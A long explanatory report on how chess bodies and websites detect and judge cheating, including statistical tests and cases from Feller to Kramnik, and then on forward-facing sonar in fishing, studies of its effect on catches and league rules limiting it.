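
Machine-learning programs look for patterns that separate the games of known cheats from those of honest players. Few people confess to cheating, so developers often train these programs on accounts that a website has already banned. The programs then learn to repeat the site's earlier decisions, including its mistakes. Users in the forum thread *Analysis of Lichess' cheating detection with Machine Learning (ML)* discussed training on the judgements of human reviewers instead, or adding games with artificial cheating.

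Reported accuracy varies widely. Patria and colleagues (2021), whose work Oxera describes, trained neural networks on 5,000 Lichess games, but the networks were right only 52 to 57 per cent of the time on new games, barely better than guessing. The researchers had to assume that a banned player had used an engine in the particular games they studied. *Detecting Deceptive Behavior in Online Chess* compared six kinds of model under simulated tournament conditions, using signs such as move timing and sudden rating changes. The best model was right 76.15 per cent of the time. The talk *Cheating Detection in Chess using Neural Network* reported 98.62 per cent.

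Even the last figure would not be good enough for automatic bans. Suppose the program misclassifies 1.38 per cent of cheats and the same share of honest players. Among 100,000 online players, 2 per cent of whom cheat, it would catch about 1,970 cheats and wrongly flag about 1,350 honest players. If only one player in 10,000 cheated, as in in-person play, more than 99 per cent of the players it flagged would be innocent. A single accuracy figure also does not show how the errors divide between missed cheats and false accusations.

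*Chess Signatures of Play* proposes a test that uses the order of events in a game as well as the totals. Honest players tend to play worse when positions become difficult, so the test checks for accuracy that rises at those points. It is also meant for continuous monitoring. Ordinary z-scores become misleading if officials recalculate them after every game, because each check gives an honest player another chance to exceed the threshold.

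The proposed test avoids this by keeping a running total that starts at 1. After each game, the total is multiplied by a factor above 1 if the game was surprising for an honest player and below 1 if it was ordinary. The threshold is 100. If the model of honest play is correct, an honest player has at most a 1 per cent chance of reaching it, however long the monitoring lasts. In one simulated match with heavy engine use, two very surprising games each multiplied the total by about 18, and it passed 100 after the tenth game.

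In simulations of up to 60 games, the test flagged none of 400 honest players. It caught 98 per cent of players with the heaviest engine help and 46 per cent of those with moderate help, but less than 3 per cent of those with light help. The simulated players behaved as the model assumed, so these figures are weak evidence of how often the test would be wrong about real people. A 1 per cent limit on false flags would be too loose for monitoring everyone, since it would allow up to 1,000 among 100,000 honest players. The paper recommends setting the limit according to the number of players monitored and leaving the final decision to people.

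## Searches, investigations and false accusations in chess

At in-person tournaments, arbiters try to keep engines out of the playing hall. FIDE sorts events into three levels of protection: standard, increased and maximum. At important events, officials usually scan players with metal detectors on the way in and may scan them again during or after a game. The Laws of Chess also let an arbiter have a player's clothes, bags or body inspected, in private and by someone of the same gender. Because nearly everyone searched is honest, it helps to scan all players, or players chosen at random, so that being stopped doesn't make anyone look like a suspect.

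Refusing a search or scan is a violation even if the player was hiding nothing. Without this rule, a cheat could avoid detection by refusing. Ivanov, the Bulgarian player who would not let officials inspect his shoes, would have broken the current regulations by that refusal alone.

Organisers can also delay the broadcast of the moves. A helper outside the hall needs the current position to consult an engine, so with a 15-minute delay, the advice will often arrive after the player has had to move. The delay makes little difference to the audience, but it does not stop a player who has a device or a helper who can see the board.

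A player who carries a phone normally loses the game. For other breaches, the Laws allow penalties ranging from a warning, through changes to the clock times or the score, to expulsion from the event. FIDE's regulations treat carrying a phone and cheating as different offences. Cheating requires deliberate use of a device or another source of advice, and it can lead to a ban of several years. A player who forgot about a phone in a coat pocket loses the game but may keep an otherwise clean record.

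### What a physical find adds

A phone can show how an engine's advice could have reached the player, which a high score on Regan's test cannot. Its contents may also show when the player used it. However, there may be an innocent explanation for the phone, which the moves help to test. For example, someone who brought a phone by mistake should have played about as well as usual.

FIDE accepts a z-score of 2.50 in support of other evidence of cheating in an in-person game, half the score it requires when statistics are the only evidence. Suppose that one player in 10,000 cheats, that half of all cheats score above 2.50, and that officials are 10,000 times as likely to catch any given cheat secretly handling a phone as any given honest player. About 0.6% of honest players would also score above 2.50, so the score alone would leave less than a 1% chance that a player cheated. Being caught with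 the phone would raise the chance to about 50%, and both together would raise it to about 99% if the two pieces of evidence are independent.

| Evidence | Chance that the player cheated |
|---|---|
| Score above 2.50 only | 0.8% |
| Phone only | 50% |
| Both | 99% |

The strengths of the two kinds of evidence can be multiplied because the two are independent among honest players. The figure of 10,000 is invented, and the true figure depends on what was found. It would be much lower for a phone that rang in a jacket, and much higher for a phone that displayed the current position.

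### From complaint to verdict

During a tournament, a player may privately tell an arbiter about a suspicion so that officials can watch the opponent. FIDE does not treat this as an accusation. A formal complaint must be written on FIDE's form and list all the grounds for it. Anyone with a FIDE identity number can file one. If the tournament is still running, the form goes to the chief fair play officer or, if there is none, to the chief arbiter. That official warns the complainant about the penalty for a manifestly unfounded complaint and then investigates. The official must send the complaint and the findings to FIDE's Fair Play Commission even after dismissing the complaint. Someone who complains after the tournament has to explain the delay.

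FIDE counts a complaint as manifestly unfounded if it rests only on the assumption that someone is playing too well for their rating. Unusually good play still creates a presumption of cheating if it produces a high enough z-score in the approved test, which, unlike a defeated opponent's impression, calculates how rarely an honest player would do so well.

The Fair Play Commission can give a case to one investigator or to a panel of up to three of its members. The panel considers physical evidence, witnesses' observations and statistics, and may ask grandmasters to assess the moves. If its members all agree that there was no cheating or too little evidence, they dismiss the complaint. Otherwise they write a report proposing a sanction, but they must first notify the accused in writing and allow a reply. The commission then votes on whether to send the case on. The proceedings are confidential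 up to this point, and the commission can refer anyone who leaks them for discipline.

FIDE's Ethics and Disciplinary Commission, a separate body, then decides on guilt. In the cases described here, its first-instance chamber has three members. The losing party has 21 days to take the decision to an appeal chamber, for a fee of 500 euros. The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) in Lausanne can hear a further appeal. Complaints about in-person events expire after five years and those about online events after one.

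National federations handle most cases from smaller tournaments. A federation's sanctions apply only in its own country unless FIDE adopts them, so a player banned in one country may still be able to compete in another.

The ethics commission can impose bans and fines, revoke titles, order unpaid work for the chess community, and suspend part of a ban on condition of good behaviour. In July 2026, a chamber ruled that it had to choose one main sanction, such as a ban or a fine, and could add only supplementary ones.

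### Feller, Rausis and Shevchenko

Sébastien Feller, a French grandmaster, won an individual gold medal at the 2010 Chess Olympiad, a team event for countries. The French federation then accused him of receiving computer moves from Cyril Marzolo, a player in France, through the team's captain, Arnaud Hauchard. The evidence came from phone messages, not from an analysis of the games. Feller denied cheating. In 2012 FIDE banned him for two years and nine months and also banned Marzolo and Hauchard. FIDE had no specialised anti-cheating body during the Olympiad and set one up in the following years. Its current rules cover captains, trainers, relatives and spectators as well as players.

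Igors Rausis, a grandmaster from Latvia who later played for the Czech Republic, reached a rating of almost 2700 in his late fifties, when most players' ratings fall. Regan's statistics had already drawn FIDE's attention to him when officials at a tournament in Strasbourg found a phone in July 2019. Rausis signed a statement that the phone was his and admitted cheating, which made it unnecessary to argue about the statistics. FIDE banned him for six years and took away his grandmaster title.

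In October 2024, organisers of the Spanish Team Championship expelled Kirill Shevchenko, a grandmaster playing for Romania, after finding a phone that they linked to him. FIDE's first-instance chamber ruled in March 2025, and the appeal decision, FIDE's *Alleged cheating at the Spanish Team Championship* (2025), followed that August. FIDE announced a ban until October 2026, with a further year suspended, and revoked Shevchenko's grandmaster title.

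### Carlsen and Niemann

On 4 September 2022, Hans Niemann, a 19-year-old American grandmaster, beat Carlsen with the black pieces at the Sinquefield Cup in St. Louis. Carlsen, then world champion, withdrew from the tournament the next day and posted a video clip in which a football manager says that speaking would get him into trouble. Many people took this as an accusation of cheating. The organisers added a 15-minute delay to the broadcast and tightened their checks. Later that month, Carlsen resigned an online game against Niemann after one move, and wrote afterwards that he believed Niemann had cheated more, and more recently, than Niemann had admitted.

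By then, Niemann had admitted to cheating online at the ages of 12 and 16, but said he had never cheated over the board. In October, Chess.com published a 72-page report concluding that he had probably cheated in more than 100 online games, some in events with prize money, and as late as August 2020, when he was 17. The report also described his rise in over-the-board chess as unusually fast and parts of his game against Carlsen as suspicious, but it found no direct evidence that he had cheated in that game or any other in-person game.

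Regan had separately examined Niemann's in-person games from the previous two years and found no sign of cheating. His method is bad at detecting occasional help, so this result could not rule out one or two signals in a single game, but it counted against the theory that regular cheating explained Niemann's rise.

Niemann sued Carlsen, Chess.com and others for at least $100 million, alleging defamation and an unlawful agreement to keep him out of competitions. In June 2023 a federal judge in Missouri dismissed the competition-law claims for good and declined to hear the defamation claims, which Niemann could still have brought in a state court. The parties settled in August, so no court decided whether the accusations were true or defamatory. Chess.com restored Niemann's account but stood by its report, and Carlsen acknowledged that there was no "determinative evidence" of cheating in their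 game in St. Louis.

That December, FIDE's ethics commission fined Carlsen 10,000 euros for leaving the tournament without a valid reason, but cleared him of making a reckless or manifestly unfounded accusation. Under FIDE's rules, a suspicion can be reasonable even if it proves wrong. Niemann had admitted to cheating online, which gave Carlsen some grounds for suspicion. Niemann still spent months answering an allegation of cheating in person that nobody had substantiated.

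### Kramnik's accusations and FIDE's ruling

Kramnik, whom Danailov had accused in 2006, began a public campaign against online cheating in 2023. He posted statistics about named players on social media, often inviting readers to draw their own conclusions, and called Chess.com's Titled Tuesday "Cheating Tuesdays". In May 2024 he used that label as the heading for a list of twelve leading players. The players he repeatedly singled out included Daniel Naroditsky, an American grandmaster well known as a teacher and commentator, who denied cheating.

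Kramnik's evidence came mainly from streaks of good results, the accuracy of games and performance ratings. Streaks are easy to misread. A player who wins 90 per cent of games against much weaker opponents has about a 1 in 194 chance of winning any particular 50 in a row. But over 10,000 games, which a keen online player can reach in a few years, that player should produce about five separate streaks of 50 wins or more. Anyone who searches the record for its most striking stretch will therefore find one that looks very unlikely on its own.

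The Fair Play Commission asked several experts to review such claims. David Smerdon, a grandmaster and economist, applied Kramnik's parameters to the top 50 blitz players on Chess.com and found their streaks normal. Regan found no evidence of cheating in the Titled Tuesday games of Naroditsky or of Hikaru Nakamura, another American grandmaster whom Kramnik had named. Kramnik replied that the experts had misdescribed his method and that he looked for streaks of results above expectation, not simply for wins. He had not published the full method, so the experts had to work from fragments.

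Naroditsky died in October 2025 at age 29. Three friends told FIDE that the accusations had distressed him deeply and left him preoccupied with proving his innocence. Kramnik denied responsibility for the death and said Naroditsky had appeared in excellent spirits on a broadcast that month. The Fair Play Commission's report mentioned the death for context without implying that the accusations caused it, and the ethics commission made no finding about the cause.

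David Navara, a Czech grandmaster, said the effects on him included panic attacks, trouble sleeping, a rapid loss of 68 rating points and, in June 2024, acute suicidal thoughts. Kramnik said that he had never accused Navara of cheating, that Navara had misunderstood a post, and that Navara had publicly blamed FIDE for his distress. Kramnik has sued Navara, Chess.com and a chess news site for defamation in Geneva.

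FIDE's management board filed a complaint against Vladimir Kramnik in November 2025, according to ChessBase's *FIDE opens case against former World Champion Vladimir Kramnik* (2025), and the Fair Play Commission added its own in December. In the ruling of 3 July 2026, FIDE's *Alleged bullying by GM Vladimir Kramnik* (2026), all three members of the chamber found Kramnik guilty of cyberbullying and of failing to act as a role model. The chamber also found him guilty, by majority, on six other charges, including psychological abuse and making reckless or manifestly unfounded accusations of cheating.

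Kramnik had argued that publishing accurate statistics does not accuse anyone. The majority answered that someone can accuse players without saying so, by repeatedly linking their names to suspicious results and inviting readers to conclude that they cheated. It also held that an accusation can be unjustified even if it later proves true, because that depends on the evidence the accuser had. Even if the statistics had justified a private inquiry, the majority found, they did not justify publishing names. The chamber noted that nobody responsible for other detection systems, including Regan's, uses them to publish data about named individuals.

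The chamber's chair, Khaled Arfa, disagreed with the majority on several charges. He thought Kramnik wanted to prompt investigations, and that the experts could not refute a method they had seen only in part. He also thought Kramnik had acceptable grounds for suspicion, and cited remarks by other leading players, including Fabiano Caruana's complaint about unchecked cheating in Titled Tuesday. The chamber agreed that the evidence did not settle whether Kramnik's method works. The majority's argument is stronger on this point, because that uncertainty is a reason for an accuser to wait, and a general complaint about an event is weak evidence against any one player.

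The Fair Play Commission asked for a four-year ban and a fine of 25,000 euros. The chamber imposed a two-year ban and twelve months of unpaid service, with the second year of the ban suspended during three years of probation. It also criticised FIDE's timing, because the posts went back to 2023 and FIDE could have acted on most of the same evidence while Naroditsky was alive. The chamber thought that the distress after his death had probably prompted the complaint.

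Kramnik appealed the July ruling to CAS, so it may not be final. CAS scheduled the hearing for 4 December 2026, according to РИА Новости's *Стала известна дата слушаний в CAS по апелляции Крамника на решение FIDE* (2026). In September, Kramnik said that he was also suing FIDE in Lausanne for about $675,000.

### Account closures and disciplinary rulings

Chess websites handle most suspected cheats differently from FIDE. Chess.com closes most of their accounts automatically, whereas FIDE took about ten months to reach a final decision on Shevchenko and almost eight to reach a first decision on Kramnik. No disciplinary body could hear all the website's cases individually, and cheats would keep playing while their cases were pending.

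FIDE's procedure gives the accused much more protection than Chess.com's does. They learn what the evidence is, can answer it and can appeal, eventually to a court outside chess. Chess.com decides appeals itself and does not disclose how it detects cheating. In Kramnik's case, FIDE's chamber refused to rely on social media posts that the parties had supplied only as links, because linked content can change or disappear before an appeal. It also published its reasons, including the dissents, so outsiders can judge them.

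Chess.com usually deals with titled players in private, which spares those wrongly flagged from public disgrace and lets those who did cheat start again. FIDE keeps its investigations confidential for much the same reason. But it publishes its rulings under the player's name, so even an acquitted player's name will appear alongside "cheating" in online search results.

Closing an account privately protects the player only as long as the company chooses to keep quiet. Chess.com closed Niemann's account privately in 2020. Two years later, after he spoke publicly about his past, it published a detailed report on him that included private correspondence. Private closures also leave other organisers unaware that a player's account was closed when they invite that player, and they allow rumours to spread. In the same report, Chess.com stated that four players in the world's top hundred had confessed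 to cheating on the site but did not name them, so readers could suspect any of the hundred.

A quick, private decision is reasonable when a player can lose only an account on one website. The case for a proper hearing is stronger when a player has more to lose, and strongest for professionals, who can also lose invitations and income. FIDE's regulations already allow it to monitor private online events that offer prize money or attract top players, but a website's decision to close an account does not by itself bar anyone from FIDE tournaments.

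## What forward-facing sonar does and whether it catches more fish

People still dispute whether forward-facing sonar helps anglers, whereas nobody doubts that an engine helps a chess player. Many tournament anglers think they can't compete without the device. Some repeat the line "If you are not scoping, you are hoping", a reference to Garmin's LiveScope, a leading brand. In studies that compared anglers with and without the device, results ranged from more than double the catch with it to a somewhat smaller catch.

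### How the device works

The transducer usually sits on the boat's small electric trolling motor. It sends out pulses of sound too high for people or fish to hear and picks up the echoes from fish, lures, branches and the lake bed. Sound travels through fresh water at about 1,480 metres per second, so the echo from a fish 15 metres away comes back after about a fiftieth of a second. The device works out the distance from this delay, and the direction from small differences in when the echo reaches different parts of the transducer. It repeats this many times a second to produce a moving picture.

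Forward-facing sonar shows a tall, narrow slice of the water ahead. Cooke, Neely and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging live sonar technologies in freshwater recreational fisheries*, give the beam of a recent Garmin model as 135 degrees high and 20 degrees wide. The angler therefore has to turn the transducer to search, and keep turning it to follow a fish that swims off to the side.

The first sonar for anglers, a "flasher" from 1957, showed the bottom and any fish directly under the boat in real time. Later models draw a scrolling picture in which only the newest edge is current and the rest shows water the boat has already crossed. Both types send sound straight down in a cone. In 10 metres of water, a 20-degree cone covers a circle on the bottom only about 3.5 metres across, so the boat has to pass almost directly over a fish to detect it. Side-imaging sonar, which arrived in 2005, reaches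 up to 243 metres to either side, but with a slight delay, and it works best for finding sunken trees and rocks. Garmin launched the first live-imaging sonar for anglers in 2015. Anglers could now watch a fish that was still some distance from the boat.

BoatUS, an American boat owners' association, points out that forward-facing sonar works only at slow speeds. Also, a trolling motor that is holding the boat in place by GPS can't always point the transducer where the angler wants to look. BoatUS expects the sonar to be of little use to people trolling for walleye or fly-fishing for trout, but considers it ideal for bass fishing on inland waters.

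Prices vary with the screen and accessories. *Garmin LiveScope 2* (Rudow, 2026) lists Garmin's current transducers at about $2,000 to $2,200, and they need a compatible display. *Evaluating Forward-Facing Sonar Impacts on Minnesota Fish* (LCCMR, 2026), the work plan for a University of Minnesota experiment, budgets $15,470 for two complete live sonar units, nearly twice the $7,996 for two conventional ones. Live sonar still costs a small fraction of what a serious tournament angler spends on a boat, a truck and entry fees.

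### The skill it replaces and the skill it demands

Without live sonar, an angler has to infer where the fish are from the season, water temperature, depth and shape of the bottom, then test each guess by casting. An hour without a bite may mean that there are no fish or that the fish don't want the lure. Live sonar largely removes that uncertainty. It also reveals fish in unexpected places, such as bass hanging in open water far from any cover. Daren Schneider, an angler from North Dakota, told ABC News that he had always looked for walleye on or near the bottom until he watched them on the screen.

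Once anglers have found a fish, they still have to make it bite. The Outdoor Wire's *Live Sonar Is Changing What We Thought We Knew About Fish* (2026) describes bass and other species following a lure for long distances and then turning away. An angler who sees this on the sonar can change the lure's speed or depth, try a different lure or give up on that fish. Choosing among these takes skill, as does steering the boat while keeping a moving fish inside a narrow beam and dropping a lure in front of it. Users also learn to tell species apart and estimate size. Clark Wendlandt, a professional who wants the technology out of B.A.S.S. events, said that at a 2024 tournament on the St. Lawrence River and Lake Ontario he cast only at smallmouth bass that looked at least three pounds.

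In snagging, a legal way to catch paddlefish in some states, the angler drags a bare hook through the water to catch the fish by its body. The fish doesn't have to bite, so finding it is most of the task. Defenders of sonar often say that it helps only people who can already fish, because it can't make a fish bite, but that argument doesn't apply to snagging. In March 2024 an angler using live sonar snagged a world-record paddlefish of 74.76 kg in Missouri, beating three earlier records from Oklahoma that had also involved live sonar.

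### What surveys of anglers found

The largest differences come from surveys in which biologists meet anglers at the water, ask about their equipment and count their catch. In 2021 the Arkansas Game and Fish Commission interviewed people from nearly 700 boats fishing for crappie, a small fish that many people catch to eat. More than a third of the anglers had live sonar on board. Zellers (2022), in *Angler survey study shows no impact from live sonar*, reports the catch rates and the share of the catch that each group kept. Multiplying the two gives the number of fish kept per hour:

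| Anglers | Crappie caught per angler-hour | Share kept | Crappie kept per angler-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| With live sonar | 2.4 | 42% | about 1.0 |
| Without live sonar | 1.1 | 64% | about 0.7 |

The sonar users caught more than twice as many fish but took home only about 40 per cent more. Andy Yung, the biologist who led the study, put the difference at about three fish per trip and thought it too small to matter to the crappie population. The two groups kept fish of almost the same size.

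Other surveys have had mixed results. Cooke and colleagues report that crappie anglers with live sonar also caught more per hour in Texas, but that surveys in Minnesota found no clear pattern in either summer or ice fishing. *How Crappie Anglers Use Forward Facing Sonar to Fish More Efficiently* (Williams, 2025) describes a three-year study of three Mississippi lakes in which users caught two to three times as many crappie as other anglers, and the share of anglers using the device rose from 20 to 70 per cent.

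None of these surveys can separate the effect of the sonar from the skill of the anglers who buy it. Someone who spends thousands of dollars on sonar probably fishes often and was probably better than average before buying it. According to the Arkansas Game and Fish Commission, Yung himself has suggested that the best anglers may have been the first to adopt live sonar, in which case they would have outfished the others anyway. The Oklahoma figures have the same problem. Paddlefish anglers whose guides used live sonar caught more fish than anglers fishing without help, but guides help in many ways besides using sonar.

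A survey by Kerkhove, Trudeau and colleagues (2024), *Understanding the role of recreational angling technology in angler expectations of catch*, helps explain why the reputation of forward-facing sonar may exceed its results. The survey covered all sonar and underwater cameras, not just live sonar. Among anglers seeking larger game fish, those with the technology expected to catch more but didn't, and they were less satisfied with their trips. Social media may also raise expectations, because people post pictures of large catches but not of trips on which they catch nothing.

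### What experiments found

An experiment can separate the effect of the device from that of the angler by assigning who uses it and when. Ben Neely, Jeff Koch and Keith Gido ran the first of two such experiments on Cedar Bluff Reservoir in Kansas between 29 November and 9 December 2021. *Live-Imaging and the Fate of Crappie Fisheries* (Neumann, Quinn and colleagues, 2024) describes the design. Sixteen pairs of anglers each fished for crappie for two days, one with live sonar and one without, in random order. All the anglers were at least moderately skilled, and each pair included someone skilled with live sonar. They fished from identical boats and could use ordinary downward and side-imaging sonar on both days.

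The pairs averaged 6.9 crappie a day with live sonar and 5.9 without it. The fish averaged 11.2 inches with sonar and 10.8 inches without it. Neither difference was statistically significant, and Neumann and colleagues concluded that live sonar does not significantly improve the catch.

However, the experiment was too small to rule out a useful gain. Over 448 hours the anglers caught only 205 fish, about 110 with live sonar and 95 without. If each catch were independent, those totals would be consistent with live sonar producing anything from roughly 10% fewer fish to 50% more. The true range is wider because crappie swim in schools, so one lucky find can produce several fish. The results do make it unlikely that live sonar doubled the catch, which is what a simple reading of the Arkansas survey would suggest.

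The second Kansas experiment was a mock tournament for blue catfish on Milford Reservoir. Sixteen of the 32 anglers had live sonar. After a day to get used to the equipment, all of them fished in five-hour sessions with the same supplied hooks and cut bait. North Carolina Sea Grant's *Will live-imaging sonar help you catch more fish?* reports that teams in both groups landed about 35 pounds of fish per session. Anglers with live sonar spent more time looking for places to fish. Afterwards they thought they would have caught about as much without it, while the other anglers thought it might have increased their catch.

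Max Wilkinson and colleagues ran a much longer experiment in the summer of 2025 on Nebish Lake in northern Wisconsin. Two teams of two fished for smallmouth bass nearly every day from late May through August. One team used forward-facing sonar for the first half of the summer and the other for the second half, so differences between the teams or between parts of the season could not easily explain the result. They fished for 512 hours and caught 1,722 bass, according to the Center for Limnology's *Want to catch more fish?*.

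Wired2Fish's *Do Anglers Using Forward-Facing Sonar Catch More Fish?* reports that the teams caught about 2.5 fewer fish per four-hour trip with sonar, or 0.64 fewer per hour, a drop of roughly a sixth. Fish caught with sonar were slightly less than an inch longer on average, but the size of the largest fish on each trip was only weakly related to sonar use.

GPS tracks of the boats suggest this was because the teams, when they had sonar, spent time searching that they could have spent casting. They moved more slowly, turned more sharply and often went out to the middle of the lake to pursue individual fish, some of them probably larger. Without sonar, they worked their way along the shore, casting where bass were likely to be.

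An angler who spends a share *s* of the day looking at the sonar screen instead of fishing must catch fish 1 / (1 − *s*) times as fast in the remaining time to end the day with the same catch. Searching for a quarter of the day means having to catch fish a third faster, and searching for half the day means having to catch them twice as fast. That is hard to do where a good angler can already guess where the fish are.

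The Nebish Lake experiment produced much more data than the Kansas experiments, but it involved only four anglers. Wired2Fish calls them experienced, whereas the Center for Limnology, which ran the experiment, describes them as undergraduate technicians. The researchers found little sign that the teams' catch rates improved as they got used to the sonar, but one summer may be too short to reach the level of a professional who has used it for years.

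### Professionals on the Bass Pro Tour

Major League Fishing's rule limiting live sonar to one period, already in force on its Bass Pro Tour in 2025, made it possible to study sonar's effect on professionals. Researchers at the Maryland Department of Natural Resources, including Ryan Gary and Joseph Love, compared the periods with and without sonar for 73 professionals at eight events, according to Outdoor News' *The forward-facing sonar study anglers have been waiting for is finally here* (2026).

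Live sonar increased catch rates at some of the eight events, "sometimes substantially", and made no difference at others, according to the Maryland Department of Natural Resources' *Black Bass Annual Review*. The size of the fish did not change at seven of them. Anglers using sonar were more likely to catch fish in deeper, more open water than around plants or docks. The department suggests that the technology gives a greater advantage in deep lakes with little cover than in shallow lakes with plenty of it.

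This is because a fish in open water stands out clearly on the screen, while an angler without sonar has little to aim at. Among weeds, echoes from the plants can hide the fish, and any good angler can tell from the plants where to cast. But anglers use the device where they expect it to work, so the location of their catches alone can't show where it helps most. The difference between events is better evidence.

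The study compared each angler's results with and without sonar, which removes the main weakness of the surveys. Its own weakness is that the anglers chose when to use the sonar. A professional who expected the fish to feed best in the morning might have used it then, when the catch would have been higher anyway. Another might have saved it for the slowest part of the day, making it look less useful than it was. Many would also have planned the day around the rule, fishing offshore during the sonar period and near the bank for the rest.

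So the comparison measures how much one period of sonar adds when anglers have planned their day around it. It does not directly measure how many fish they would have caught with sonar all day or with none. To find that out, an organiser would have to assign the periods at random, which professionals competing for prize money might not accept.

### Why the results differ

Skill probably explains part of the difference between the Bass Pro Tour and Nebish Lake results. Professionals can read the screen quickly and cast accurately to the fish they see, so they spend less time searching. Before either study, Cooke and colleagues had suggested that the benefit might be mostly limited to guides, tournament anglers and other skilled users. The venue may also matter, because the Nebish Lake study covered only one lake and even the professionals gained nothing at some venues.

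The species matters too. Crappie gather in schools away from the shore, so an angler who finds one often finds many. That fits the high catches in Arkansas and Mississippi, although the Kansas crappie experiment found at most a modest gain. The catfish anglers fished with cut bait, so a live view of how fish reacted to a lure was probably less useful to them.

The studies also differed in what they compared live sonar with. The Kansas crappie anglers still had other modern sonar on days without live sonar, which may have reduced the benefit of adding it. At Nebish Lake, the team without technology caught more than the team with live sonar. The Minnesota researchers plan to compare live sonar with conventional downward sonar, the choice most boat owners face.

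### Advantage in a tournament

Live sonar could help anglers catch more fish per hour without changing who wins. If it increased every professional's catch by 20 per cent, the final ranking would stay the same. It affects who wins only if some anglers have it and others don't, or if some gain more from it than others. Most professionals now have it, so the second possibility matters more. An average over 73 anglers provides little evidence about how much gains differ, because the same average could come from equal gains for everyone or very large gains for a few.

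Whether sonar helps also depends on the tournament format. In many bass tournaments only an angler's five heaviest fish count, so an angler who already has five gains nothing from another small one. This could favor the sonar teams at Nebish Lake despite their lower catch. A fish's weight rises roughly with the cube of its length, so an extra inch on a 14-inch bass adds about a fifth to its weight. But the advantage is uncertain because the link between sonar and the largest fish is weak, and on the Bass Pro Tour the fish were usually no larger.

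Robbins, in *Forward Facing Sonar Rules Explained for 2026*, found that several of the best-known users of live sonar finished near the top of 2025 events on waters that people thought unsuited to it. Patrick Walters, Kyoya Fujita and Taku Ito came second, third and fourth at the Sabine River, and Fujita also came third at Okeechobee. They are evidently good anglers whatever the conditions, so their success elsewhere can't all be due to sonar. But Robbins's list leaves out sonar specialists who did badly at those events, so it can't show how much sonar normally helps.

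Tournament figures are clearer for omnidirectional sonar, a different device that large sea-going boats use to search in every direction at once. Three scientists analysed two years of catches at the Big Rock Blue Marlin Tournament in North Carolina and found that boats with the device had catch rates 60 to 84 per cent higher than boats without it, according to Sport Fishing's *How Does Omni Sonar Affect Catch Rates?*. But as in the crappie surveys, the owners who bought the equipment may also have had better crews.

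The Maryland analysis is the strongest evidence that live sonar gives professionals an advantage in bass tournaments on some lakes, but nobody has shown that it does everywhere.

### Effects on fish stocks

Whether the technology harms fish populations is a separate question from whether it makes tournaments unfair. One or two extra fish can decide a tournament but would make no difference to a lake. If everyone on a lake catches more, the competition stays fair but the stock may suffer.

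So far biologists have found little sign of harm. Yung saw no effect on crappie across Arkansas, where about 65 per cent of them die each year anyway and young fish quickly replace them. Eric Sanft of the Minnesota Department of Natural Resources told ABC News that an analysis of lakes statewide showed no negative impacts. Wilkinson and colleagues concluded that their results did not support banning the device on the grounds that it greatly increases catches, although Greg Sass, one of the researchers, was reluctant to apply the results to all species and waters.

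Some managers have acted as a precaution. Mississippi reduced its crappie limits, and Minnesota has proposed cutting the daily limit for walleye from six to four, partly because of fish-finding technology. Lower limits protect the stock however people find their fish, and officials don't have to decide which kinds of sonar count as "live".

Limits on how many fish people keep do less to protect species that they usually release, such as bass. In Texas, anglers now catch large bass in winter at depths of 10 to 15 metres, where the fish used to be hard to find. Fish brought up quickly from that depth can suffer barotrauma, an injury caused by the change in pressure, and may die after release. Sonar also lets people pursue the same large fish again and again. Guides in Oklahoma have reported catching some record-sized paddlefish repeatedly, and the effects on the fish's health are unknown.

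Better fish-finding can also hide a population decline from biologists, who often treat the catch per hour as a sign of how many fish there are. In the simplest model, the catch per hour equals *qN*, where *N* is the number of fish and *q* is the share an angler catches in an hour. If the population halves while sonar doubles *q*, the catch per hour stays the same and the population appears stable. Fisheries scientists call this hyperstability. To detect it, they need counts that don't depend on anglers, such as netting surveys, or at least a record of who was using sonar.

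Minnesota has approved $676,000 for a study intended to answer some of these questions by June 2029. Researchers will fish for walleye with live sonar and with conventional sonar, in summer and through the ice. They will also pay guides to fish for muskie, a large predator, with and without live sonar. They will use the catch rates to model how different levels of sonar use would affect fish populations in different types of lake.

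## How fishing leagues limit sonar

The leagues had to decide what to do about live sonar before anyone had measured how much it helps professionals. The three main professional bass leagues in the United States have different rules. B.A.S.S. bans the technology at some events, Major League Fishing limits the hours of use, and the National Professional Fishing League (NPFL), founded in 2021, bans it completely.

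### How B.A.S.S. came to flip coins

In October 2023, B.A.S.S. (2023) announced that anglers could keep using live sonar in its top competition, the Elite Series, while a company committee studied its effects. Staff would inspect the equipment on every Elite boat at the start of the 2024 season. After each event, they would ask the top ten finishers how long they had used live sonar and where they had mounted it. The committee would compare the answers with catch rates and tournament weights.

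Because the survey covered only the top ten, it could measure how much the leaders relied on live sonar, but not whether sonar was the reason they finished ahead. Even if all ten had watched the screen most of the day, the rest of the field might have done the same.

The first limits came in 2025. Sports Illustrated's *2025 Forward Facing Sonar Rules Official Guide* explains that Elite anglers could previously mount any number of live transducers anywhere on the boat. B.A.S.S. limited them to one, chosen from an approved list and fixed to the trolling motor at the bow. It also set a 55-inch limit on screens, which it justified as a safety measure because large screens can block the driver's view. It scheduled more varied lakes and rivers so that anglers would need a wider range of techniques.

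A single transducer is enough to find and follow a fish, and Robbins judged that the equipment limits made little or no difference to results. The choice of waters probably mattered more. B.A.S.S. said the winners of nearly half the 2025 events relied mainly on traditional tactics, but live sonar still influenced results throughout the season. Fans complained, and the board representing the Elite anglers asked for tighter limits.

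B.A.S.S. adopted the present rule on 2 September 2025, according to Outdoor News. B.A.S.S. paired eight of the nine events for 2026 and flipped a coin to decide which event in each pair would allow live sonar and which would ban it. A separate flip decided the ninth event, and five events in total ended up allowing sonar. Davy Hite, a former winner of the B.A.S.S. championship, the Bassmaster Classic, said that the season's best angler would now have to "excel both with and without live sonar".

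The coin toss makes it hard to accuse B.A.S.S. of picking lakes to suit particular anglers or sponsors. But live sonar may end up banned on shallow, weedy water, where it matters little, and allowed on a deep, open lake.

In September, Outdoor News' *B.A.S.S. to keep technology format for 2027 Elite Series* (2026) reported that B.A.S.S. would keep the same structure for another year. The new coin flips resulted in a ban on live sonar at Lake St. Clair, where smallmouth bass anglers now rely heavily on it, according to Fox News' *Bassmaster pro Cooper Gallant says bass fishing is actually more fun* (2026). The 2026 Classic allowed live sonar without a coin flip because the competitors had qualified under the 2025 rules. Anglers may also use it at the 2027 Classic, but not at the 2028 one.

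### Limits by the hour and a complete ban

Over a season, an Elite angler needs to fish well both with and without live sonar. Anglers on Major League Fishing's Bass Pro Tour need to do both on the same day, because they may use live sonar in only one of three daily periods. The league extended this idea to its other professional and amateur circuits in 2026.

| Competition | Live sonar in 2026 |
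|---|---|
| B.A.S.S. Elite Series | Five events with it, four without |
| Major League Fishing: Bass Pro Tour | One of three periods a day |
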